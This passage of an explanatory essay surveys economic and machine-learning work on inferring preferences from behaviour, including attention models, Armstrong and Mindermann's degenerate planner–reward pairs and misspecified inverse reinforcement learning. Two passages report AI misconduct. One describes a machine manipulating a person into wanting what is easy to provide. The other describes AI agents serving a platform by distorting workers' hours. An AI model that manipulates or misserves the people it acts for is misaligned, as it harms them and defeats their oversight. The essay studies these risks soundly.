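They then checked whether chance could easily have produced such fits. Fits to a single ranking passed this test for 68% of the inconsistent people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment. Every perfect shortlisting fit also passed, but none of the perfect fits for the two attention models did, because those models fit random choices so often. This is some reason to treat many of the inconsistent knitters as people with one ranking who occasionally slip.

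The closest ranking is not necessarily the true one. Choosing the ranking with the fewest mistakes assumes that mistakes are rare and unsystematic, and it rules out a ranking that needs two changes as completely as one that needs eight. If the person in the example overlooks z whenever the menu has three items, her choice of x from the full menu is the misleading one. Under overwhelming choice, z is better than x, so the closest ranking gets that comparison wrong.

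### How much attention to assume

The attention models also cannot identify the welfare of people whose choices are consistent. The observer can suppose that these people noticed only what they took, so any welfare ordering fits their behavior. Shortlisting has the same problem, because the first criterion can account for every choice and leave the second undetermined. The observer therefore learns nothing from these models about the welfare of the 195 people who chose dresses consistently, while ordinary revealed preference gives a complete ranking for each of them.

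In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) measured how much choices reveal about welfare under different models, in an experiment with 113 students at Waseda University in Japan. The students chose from 20 menus, each offering two to eight of ten ways to receive 2,400 yen in installments. Under the rational model, their choices revealed 63% of the 45 possible comparisons on average. Under limited attention, overwhelming choice and two versions of shortlisting, they revealed at most about 2%, or roughly one comparison per person.

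One remedy is to assume that people always notice at least two options. Suppose someone takes x from x and z, x from x, y and w, and y from y and w. These choices are consistent, so limited attention alone reveals nothing. With the extra assumption, an observer can reason as follows:

1. She compared both options in each pair, so x is better than z, and y is better than w.
2. From x, y and w, she compared x with at least one of the others, so x is better than y or better than w.
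3. If x is better than y, it is also better than w, because y is better than w. So x is better than w in either case.

Only y could still be better than x. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) applied different minimums to the students' choices.

| Minimum number of options noticed | Students who fit | Random choosers who fit | Average share of comparisons revealed |
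|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% | about 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| All | 34% | 0% | 63% |

Raising the minimum from one to two barely worsens the model's fit and yields about ten times as many comparisons. With a minimum of one, the choices of 63% of students reveal no preference. With a minimum of two, the choices of every student the model fits reveal at least five comparisons. Each further increase gives more information about fewer people.

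Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) find that the average share of comparisons rises to about 20% when they assume that people consider at least two options. The share is about the same whichever model of attention or shortlisting they add, and even if they place no other restriction on what people notice. Almost all of the information about welfare in these data therefore comes from this assumption, and the details of the attention models add very little.

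The minimum is still an assumption about behavior that can be wrong. It implies that people notice both options whenever there are only two, so it is refuted by anyone whose choices between pairs form a circle, including the person who chose among x, y and z. It would also be a poor assumption for pension enrollment, because the observer would count an employee who never noticed the form as preferring the default.

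### Using prices to learn about attention

Prices can provide some of the missing information if they affect attention in a known way. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* considers consumers who either buy a product or go without it. Each consumer notices the product only if its price is below a personal threshold, and buys it if she notices it and thinks it is worth the price. The thresholds differ between people, but everyone in the model has the same income and values the product equally. As some evidence for such thresholds, the paper cites a survey experiment in which price was the only one of 16 smartphone features that students used to rule phones out.

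The observer sees what share of consumers buy at each price. As the price rises, some stop buying because they no longer notice the product, although it is still worth the money to them. To find out what it is worth, the observer must also assume that at every price some consumers still notice the product. These consumers stop buying only when the product is no longer worth its price. Since everyone values it equally, the lowest price at which nobody buys must be its value.

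Suppose 75% of consumers buy at $1, 50% at $2, 25% just below $3, and none at $3. The product is then worth $3 to everyone. If the price rises from $1 to $2, the 50% who keep buying each lose $1. The 25% who stop each lose $2, which is more than the price increase, because they mistakenly give up a product worth $3 to them that they were getting for $1.

In this example, sales fall suddenly from 25% to zero, as they must if some attentive consumers remain until the end. If sales instead decline smoothly to zero, the assumption cannot hold. The last buyers may have stopped because they no longer noticed the product, so the price at which sales reach zero gives only a lower limit on its value.

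Sales may also decline smoothly because everyone pays attention but some people value the product more than others. The paper proves that whenever a standard rational model of this kind fits the data, the attention model fits too, but the two models lead to different conclusions about welfare. Suppose that the share who buy falls steadily from everyone at a price of zero to nobody at $3. When the price rises from $1 to $2, a third of consumers stop buying. In the rational model, each of them loses less than $1, because they switch as soon as the product costs more than it is worth to them. In the attention model, each loses at least $2. The average loss across all consumers is 50 cents in the rational model and at least $1 in the attention model, so a government that relied on the rational model when considering a tax could underestimate the harm by half or more.

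The assumption that everyone values the product equally is strong, and the paper acknowledges the related drawback that its estimate of one consumer's loss relies on the behavior of other, more attentive consumers. Where an experiment is possible, showing the same consumer the product in a way she cannot miss would give more direct evidence.

Other settings offer different ways to find people who must be paying attention. Wang and Ahn (2025), in *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup*, study WIC, an American program that helps low-income families with young children buy food. They assume that families already using the program are aware of it the following month, so a family that leaves has chosen to leave. Families outside the program may have rejected it or not thought about it.

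Among enrolled families who had to prove again that they were eligible, 94.4% stayed in the program. Only 4.0% of eligible families outside it joined in a given month. If both groups valued the program equally and faced the same paperwork, 94.4% of the outside families who considered joining would do so, which implies that about 4% consider it in any month. Families outside the program may value it less, so Wang and Ahn allow for differences between households in their full model. They estimate that having an infant raises attention to the program as much as an extra $54 in benefits would, but affects the decision to participate only as much as an extra $11.

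The distinction affects which policy looks better. In the simulations, messages that persuade current participants to stay increase participation more than reminders to families who have left. But the reminders produce more benefit per dollar of public spending, because the families who return tend to be those who value the program most.

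## When the mechanism is unknown too

An observer who doesn't know what distorts a person's choices could list several possible mechanisms and use the data to choose between them. Benkert and Netzer give a small example with two mechanisms that no data can distinguish. A person chooses between two options, a and b, in two frames. Suppose the options are lunches, and the frames are ordering the day before and ordering at the counter. Under one mechanism, she picks the better lunch when she orders the day before and the worse one at the counter. Under the other, she does the reverse.

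| Mechanism | Better lunch | Orders the day before | Orders at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right the day before | a | a | b |
| Right the day before | b | b | a |
| Right at the counter | a | b | a |
| Right at the counter | b | a | b |

Suppose she orders a the day before and b at the counter. The first mechanism implies that a is better for her, and the second implies that b is. If she does the opposite, the implications are reversed. An observer who knew the mechanism could learn her preference from a single order, but one who considers both mechanisms possible will never learn it. Ordering the same lunch in both frames would refute both mechanisms, but nothing she orders could refute only one.

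Benkert and Netzer's condition for avoiding this problem applies to a distortion function and a welfare ordering together. Suppose the observer has a list of possible distortion functions. A pair (d, ≻) is virtually identifiable if, for every pair (d′, ≻′) on the list with ≻′ different from ≻, there is at least one frame f in which

d(≻, f) ≠ d′(≻′, f).

A pair of welfare ordering and mechanism is virtually identifiable if nobody with a different ordering would behave the same way in every frame, under any of the listed mechanisms. The earlier definition of an identifiable ordering compared only people with the same mechanism. In the lunch example, both orderings are identifiable under each mechanism, but none of the four pairs is virtually identifiable.

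They prove in Proposition 5 that observing the person in every frame reveals an optimal frame if and only if the true pair is virtually identifiable. As with a single known mechanism, the result requires every pair to have at least one frame that causes no mistakes, and the proof is similar. The observer doesn't need to identify the mechanism, as long as every mechanism that fits the observed choices gives the same welfare ordering.

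If every ordering is identifiable under a given mechanism, the observer can add the rational model to the list and still identify every ordering. Someone who shows the same ranking in every frame must be showing her true ranking, because a rational person always shows it and a person subject to the other mechanism shows it in at least one frame. But if every listed mechanism has the frame-cancellation property, the observer can't rule out any frame, as when he knows that a shopper satisfices with a fixed standard but not how high the standard is.

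### Turning the ranking upside down

The two mechanisms in the lunch example are mirror images, and every mechanism has a mirror image of this kind. For any distortion function D, define another by

D′(≻) = D(reverse of ≻).

Whatever data D explains with a welfare ordering, D′ explains equally well with the reverse of that ordering.

The shopper chose as if c ≻ a ≻ b on Mondays and a ≻ c ≻ b on Fridays. If she satisfices with perfect recall and the products are displayed alphabetically, her welfare ordering is c ≻ a ≻ b. Now suppose instead that she takes the first product that is bad enough, and goes back for the worst if none is. Her welfare ordering must then be b ≻ a ≻ c. On Mondays only c is bad enough, so she passes over a and b to reach it. On Fridays a is bad enough too, and she takes it because it comes first. This story is ridiculous, but it explains all her choices, and it could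 explain any others that satisficing could.

A mechanism and its mirror image therefore pass or fail every test together. An observer who considers both possible can't rank any pair of options, because whenever an ordering remains possible, so does its reverse.

If the distortion function can take any form, every welfare ordering is consistent with the data, because the observer can always suppose that people would display exactly the observed orderings whatever they truly prefer. The observer can even make any chosen ordering the unique answer by assuming that only people with that ordering would display all the orderings in the data.

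### Planners and reward functions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method that infers what people want from what they do, so that a machine can act on their behalf. Researchers usually assume that people choose optimally, or that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the machine could learn without such an assumption.

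They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy, π, gives the action she takes in every possible situation.
- The reward function, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation, according to how much she values it.
- The planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all her rationality and all her biases.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann give the machine the best possible chance by assuming that it already knows her whole policy. It can predict what she would do in any situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

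By Theorem 1, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy from every reward function, so the person's behavior rules out no reward function. Her behavior also rules out very few planners, since it excludes only those that cannot produce her policy from any reward function.

A machine that acts for her without knowing her reward function can do badly. Its regret is the total reward it could have obtained for her minus the total it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' result that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

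This is because R and −R are both candidates. Suppose the machine's possible policies are worth between −10 and 10 to her under R, and no other reward function gives a wider range. The worst possible regret is then 20. A policy worth 2 under R has a regret of 8 if R is correct. If −R is correct, the same policy is worth −2 and the best one is worth 10, so the regret is 12. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so one of them must be at least 10.

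Theorem 1 implies that strange explanations exist, and Armstrong and Mindermann construct three, which they call degenerate. For example, a woman might set her alarm every evening for six the next morning, then switch it off when it rings and go back to sleep. Most people would say that she wants to get up early and lacks the willpower, but the degenerate pairs explain the same behavior differently.

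| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst action |

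Any pair of a planner p and a reward R also has a negative that produces the same policy. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is her policy. If the sensible explanation is that she wants to get up early but is weak-willed, the negative explanation is that she wants to stay in bed and is bad at pursuing that goal in exactly the way that makes her set an alarm.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

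When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer a simple one, a principle known as Occam's razor. This preference makes learning possible in many other settings where it would be impossible without assumptions, so one might expect it to rule out these odd explanations too.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A row of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a row of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the row can print it.

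They show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy.
2. Another short addition turns a program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

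They call a programming language c-reasonable if conversions like these never add more than c to the length of the program. For example, if c is 1,000 bits and the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,001,000 bits. Negating both parts of a pair is also a short addition, so the negated pair is at most slightly longer than the original. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

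Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. The planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch how to make the other two degenerate pairs nearly as fast. Requiring only one of the two parts to be simple doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward function or a trivial planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would admit others, such as one that uses the first degenerate explanation in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

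The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor had built that answer into the language. For any two languages, an explanation's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Theorists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

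### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that a reasonable pair is far from the simplest. They call a pair reasonable if it fits human judgments about what people want and where they go wrong. They don't define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the original problem.

They give three informal arguments that reasonable pairs are more complex. One is that a reasonable pair has to describe biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, since in two of them she never makes mistakes and in the third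 everything she does is a mistake.

Their second argument is that people disagree about what is rational, so any particular account of rationality adds information that isn't in the policy. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. The third argument is that people have looked for a simple way to get from behavior to preferences for thousands of years without finding one.

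These arguments are not conclusive. A reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, because the behavior is complex too. If the shortest program for her policy represents what she wants and how she pursues it, the degenerate pairs must be slightly longer, since they are built from that program. The extra information in a reasonable pair doesn't settle the matter, because any program that produces the policy contains some information beyond the policy. A long, unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that nothing simple exists.

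Even if the conjecture is false, the negative of the reasonable pair would be almost as simple. Picking the shorter of the two would mean deciding what someone wants based on the few symbols needed to write a minus sign. In a slightly different language, the minus sign might be in the other pair.

### Choosing the mechanism in advance

Armstrong and Mindermann's results are consistent with the earlier cases, in which an observer recovered a complete welfare ordering from two days of shopping, because the two approaches concern different questions.

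| | Rubinstein and Salant | Armstrong and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | One ordering of a finite set of options | A reward function, and the planner |
| Assumed mechanism | One distortion function, or a short list | Any planner at all |
| What one preference can produce | Possibly several observed orderings | Exactly one policy |
| Data | Orderings from some circumstances | What the person would do in every situation |
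| Result | The orderings that fit, possibly one or none | Every reward function fits |

Armstrong and Mindermann's machine has far more data than Rubinstein and Salant do but learns far less, because Rubinstein and Salant assume a mechanism. They fix D before they look at the data, which rules out its mirror image and nearly every other mechanism. They themselves conclude that meaningful inferences about welfare require assumptions about how preferences lead to behavior.

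Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior, and observation alone can't establish them. The two compare their result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

An assumed distortion function usually combines a claim that choices can test with one that they can't. For example, an observer might assume that a shopper can go back to products she has passed over, and that she stops at a product because it is good enough rather than because it is bad enough. Monday's choices supported the first claim by refuting satisficing without recall. No choice can test the second, which determines whether the observer recommends her best product or her worst.

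Bernheim's objection that different models can fit equally well is therefore always correct in principle, but it matters more when the competing models are believable. The theory that shoppers look for bad products can be rejected without an experiment. Projection bias and weak self-control are both believable, and either could explain why a woman changes her mind about anesthetics during labor.

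### Allowing only some planners

The most common reply is to allow only planners that resemble real people. A popular choice in machine learning is a planner that takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, with this planner, the machine still can't determine the reward function completely, but all the reward functions that fit differ only by a term that depends on the situations the person moves between.

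This remaining freedom can be important. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the machine can always fit the behavior perfectly by setting

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. This fits because it makes every future situation worth zero, so that a person with this reward function acts as if only the present mattered. In terms of her real reward function r, it equals

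r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of being in a situation, s′ is the situation that comes next, and β is the weight she gives to the future.

For example, suppose a student dislikes studying but usually studies before an exam to pass. The formula treats studying as something she enjoys for its own sake. Both accounts fit what she does now, but they predict different behavior if the university cancels the exam, so an experiment that canceled it could show which is right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits, so an observer doesn't always need to choose among them.

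Changing the circumstances does not help if the planner is unknown, because the negative planner with the negative reward function predicts the same behavior as the original pair, with or without the exam.

Researchers can also allow a wider range of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as impatience. They also mention a method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes, which they consider a promising first try. Both approaches assume that people are roughly rational or that their mistakes take a known form. How much harm a slightly wrong assumption does is a separate question.

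Sometimes it is easier to assume something about the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player who is serving and wants to win the game. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the observer can use the player's choices, with some further restrictions, to infer what the player believes about the chances of winning. Kőszegi and Rabin did the same in their coin example, where they assumed that a person likes money and then inferred the gambler's fallacy.

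### A small amount of freedom is enough

An observer can exclude people who systematically want the opposite of what they choose and still learn nothing. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows this for the comparisons that companies use to train chatbots. People see two answers and pick the better one, and the company trains a model to predict their choices. Xing assumes that the logarithm of the odds of picking the first answer is

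η + β(v₁ − v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the true values of the answers, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a tendency to pick the first answer for other reasons, such as its length or position. Attention can be zero but not negative, so a better answer can never put people off by being better.

Suppose people pick the first answer 73% of the time, which makes the logarithm of the odds about 1. All three of these explanations fit:

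| Other reasons, η | Attention, β | Advantage of the first answer, v₁ − v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |

In the first row, the first answer is slightly better. In the second row, it is much better, but people barely notice the difference. In the third row, it is worse, and people pick it because it looks good. According to Xing's Proposition 3, if attention and the other reasons for a choice can differ from one comparison to the next, any set of values fits any such data. This ambiguity remains even with more comparisons, a larger model or a prior belief that doesn't separate these influences.

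If the observer assumes there are no other reasons, they can rule out the third row. They can then tell from the majority which answer is better, but not by how much. This assumption can also be wrong, since people may well prefer a confident answer that contains a subtle error.

Real votes can show that a simple account of this kind is wrong without showing what should replace it. Xing analyzed about 15,000 decisive votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. If one score per chatbot explained the votes, circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, could arise only by chance. A measure of circularity was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations of chance alone, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Uneven attention could cause these circles, but so could combining votes from people with different tastes and questions.

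*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating a reward function learned from people's comparisons as a measure of welfare. Training a chatbot on that function can make it more useful, but a claim about welfare also requires explaining why people made the comparisons they did.

### Asking people, or looking inside

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives some support for asking people what they want. It considers two possible worlds that would produce the same records of a person's life, although a different action is best for her in each. A method that relies only on the records must choose each action equally often in both worlds, so it can't choose the right one more than half the time in both, however long the records are. An experiment, a justified restriction on the possible worlds, or a direct and reliable statement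 of what she wants could distinguish the two worlds.

It is hard to know whether a statement is reliable. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a person's policy includes what she says. If the woman with the alarm says she wishes she got up earlier, some planner can produce both that sentence and the rest of her behavior, whatever she wants. Most people would believe her, and probably should, but they would be assuming that people usually mean what they say about themselves. An observer has to add that assumption to the data.

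One could also examine how a person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only an unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the probabilities that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, yet both explain the call.

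If Alice were a computer program, an observer could look for a line that makes her call when the cards make a win likely, or one that makes her call when Bob's behavior makes a loss likely. This would reveal what she wants if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A human brain has no labels, so an observer would first have to work out what each part represents. If Alice were human, watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would be more practical. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work, but only because observers already make many normative assumptions about other people.

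People routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people who agree must share assumptions they didn't learn from behavior alone, because the theorem applies to human observers too. They suggest identifying the smallest set of such assumptions and building them into machines.

That plan seems reasonable for cases like the alarm, where nearly everyone would give the same explanation. It is less promising when people's judgments conflict. People are worse at seeing their own biases than other people's, and even the order of the questions can change how they describe their values. A machine that learned from these judgments would need a further assumption about whose to trust and when.

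### Acting when several answers remain

If several reward functions still fit a person's choices, a machine could give each a probability and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how this could lead the machine to manipulate her. Suppose it gives 99% probability to a sensible reward function and 1% to one under which whatever it persuades her to want is good for her. Leaving her alone is worth 10 under both. Manipulating her into wanting something easy to provide is worth 9.9 under the first and 100 under the second. Manipulation therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8, so the machine manipulates her even though it is almost certain that this harms her.

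A more cautious approach is to work out what follows from every explanation that fits the choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for predictions of what an agent might do, using all the models compatible with its past behavior. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) do it for welfare when an AI agent makes choices for a worker, such as how many hours to work. The government sees her income but doesn't know how the agent turned her preferences into a decision.

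Economists who study income tax usually assume that workers choose their own hours as well as possible. A worker's last dollar of income is then worth just as much to her as the effort of earning it, so a tiny change in her hours makes no difference to her welfare. An AI agent that misunderstands her, or also serves a platform that wants more work done, may leave her working too much or too little. Zhang and colleagues measure this by how much her welfare would change if she earned slightly more:

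ξ = u′(c)(1 − T′) − v′(ℓ)/θ.

Here u′(c) is the value to her of a little more spending, T′ is the tax rate on her last dollar, v′(ℓ) is the burden of a little more work, and θ is what she earns per unit of work. She is working too much for her own good if ξ is negative and too little if it is positive.

Zhang and colleagues prove that two economies can have the same income distribution and the same response to taxes even though a tax change affects welfare differently in each. In one of their constructions, the economies differ in the rules the agents follow but not in workers' preferences, and in another the reverse is true. The government therefore can't infer either the mechanism or the preferences from its data without outside information about the other.

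They keep every combination of preferences and productivity that fits the worker's income and any other evidence, rather than picking one explanation, and report the lowest and highest welfare among these combinations. Suppose a tax increase leads the agent to cut a worker's income by $100. If the evidence implies only that her last dollar of income is worth between 20 cents less and 10 cents more to her than the effort of earning it, the change in her hours could be worth anything from a $10 loss to a $20 gain. If a survey then shows that she wants to work less, the range narrows to between zero and a $20 gain. The government now knows that the change in hours doesn't harm her, although it still doesn't know how the agent makes decisions.

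Bounds for the whole population have to weight workers by how much their incomes respond to the tax, because agents might serve most workers well on average but badly overwork the few whose hours change. If the government could measure the average of ξ with these weights, along with the usual tax statistics, it could calculate exactly how a small tax change affects welfare.

The direction of the distortion would be hard to guess, since even knowing an agent's instructions may not be enough to know which way it errs. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,500 trials in which five AI models recommended weekly hours to hypothetical workers, with a score displayed for each option. When told to choose the highest score, the models did so in virtually every trial. When also told to favor completed work for a platform, Claude still nearly always chose the highest score. When GLM departed from the highest score,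 it usually recommended fewer hours, mainly for the highest-paid workers. When GPT-mini did, it usually recommended more hours, mainly for the lowest-paid. Qwen made substantial changes in both directions. These were recommendations in an artificial setting, so they don't show how real workers' hours would change.

Companies could narrow the bounds by disclosing their agents' objectives, publishing how recommendations vary with wages and taxes, or letting auditors see records of decisions. If the agent stays the same, more information can rule out explanations, but a platform might change its agent once it has to disclose how the agent works.

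Zhang and colleagues also assume that the hours a worker would choose for herself are the best for her, so their method allows for mistakes by the AI agent but not by the worker. If she would overwork even when choosing for herself, her choice is not a reliable standard. A survey of how much she wants to work would then narrow the bounds, but possibly around the wrong answer.

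## How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Even after ruling out absurd planners, an observer is left with planners that are only roughly right, because nobody's behavior follows a simple formula exactly. In the shopping example, assuming the wrong display order reversed the conclusion about two products. That example leaves open whether a nearly correct planner, applied to plenty of data, gives a nearly correct reward function.

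Most work in inverse reinforcement learning uses one of two planners. Under optimal choice, the person always takes a best action. Noisy choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is the exponential planner from the previous section. The probability that she takes action a in situation s is proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. If one of two actions is better by 1, she takes it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. A third planner, maximum causal entropy, assumes that she maximizes her reward plus a bonus for varying her behavior.

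### A tiny bias and a large error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the inferred reward gets more accurate as the assumed planner does. Their reward function depends on an unknown parameter θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the planner's error by its divergence from the person's behavior, which is roughly how much her actions would surprise someone who used the planner to predict them.

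The first result is that a slightly wrong model of how a person chooses can lead an observer to a very wrong conclusion about her preferences. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers small numbers if θ is near 0 and large ones if θ is near 1. The observer assumes that she usually picks numbers she prefers but sometimes errs at random. This is almost right, except that when θ is near 0, the probability density in a tiny interval ending at 1 is a billion times higher than the observer's model implies. The interval is so narrow that she still hardly ever picks a number from it. But if the observer sees only one choice, and it is 1, they infer that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0.

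Theorem 2 generalizes the example to any problem with continuous actions and any finite data set. However small a divergence from the model we allow, some person within that limit could have produced the data even though the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

The proof places the odd intervals around exactly the actions in the data, and only for the person's true θ. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Each observed action has the highest density of any action available to her, but the data as a whole are unrepresentative, and an observer who watched her again would probably see quite different actions.

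### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result, Theorem 3, gives a guarantee:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between her behavior and the planner.

Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error by about 30%. The guarantee requires that only one value of θ fits best, and that her behavior and the planner are both strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means the logarithm of each action's probability has a single peak as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c. For example, if raising the value of chocolate has made her less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further cannot make her more likely to do so.

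Hong and colleagues construct a small navigation problem in which this harmless-sounding condition fails. Going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6, so even a nearly optimal person's choices violate the condition.

They also limit the divergence that particular biases can cause. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

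2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

This limit can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500. A divergence that large would mean the planner assigns almost zero probability to her ordinary behavior.

The experiments are more informative about likely errors. In three versions of an 8-by-4 grid, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, with a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. The observer inferred the value of the goal, which could be between 1 and 4. In the game Lunar Lander, the observer inferred the location of a landing pad from 10,000 observations of a pilot who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all of these tests,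 small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their pooled behavior. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's planner mixed nearly optimal flying with this imitation. As the imitation's share rose, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate, and no small divergence between the planner and the players led to a large error.

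This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one route from a wrong planner to the right one. When researchers refine a planner by adding one psychological bias at a time, some additions may not help. Every test also involved estimating only a single number.

### Which departures the standard planners tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put no such limit on the reward function, which can assign any number to any move from one situation to another. Let f be the planner that the observer assumes and g the true one. A person with reward function R₂ behaves according to g(R₂), and the observer infers some R₁ for which f(R₁) is the same behavior. The assumed planner is robust to the true one if

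f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

The definition also requires that f gives an equivalent reward function when f is correct, and that the person never does anything f treats as impossible. Skalse and Abate count two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed planner | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
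|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Noisy choice | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The noisy-choice model does well by the weaker standard because the observer can treat whatever a person does most often as best for her. This gives the wrong answer for the woman with the alarm if she really wants to get up early but usually doesn't.

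An equivalence test rejects an inferred reward function that is slightly wrong just as it rejects one that is the opposite of the truth. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the test with a distance between 0 and 1. They remove the parts of each reward function that never affect the comparison of policies, rescale what is left to a standard size, and measure how far apart the results are. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. A small distance guarantees that a machine pursuing one reward function instead of the other will lose little reward as measured by the other.

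With this distance, they show that a model of noisy choice always infers a reward within ε of the truth if and only if the person acts exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a similar condition and proves that the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the person's own behavior would, apart from the usual error from limited data. The condition covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. It also covers a wrong noise level, because a person whose choices are twice as noisy as assumed acts like someone with the assumed noise level and rewards half as large.

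Even when a person's choices closely match the planner's predictions, the inferred ranking of her options can be wrong. With β equal to 1, she picks a 50.1% of the time if a is better for her than b by 0.004, and 49.9% of the time if b is better by the same amount. A change of 0.2 percentage points in how often she picks a therefore reverses the inferred ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner in which behavior changes continuously with the reward has this weakness.

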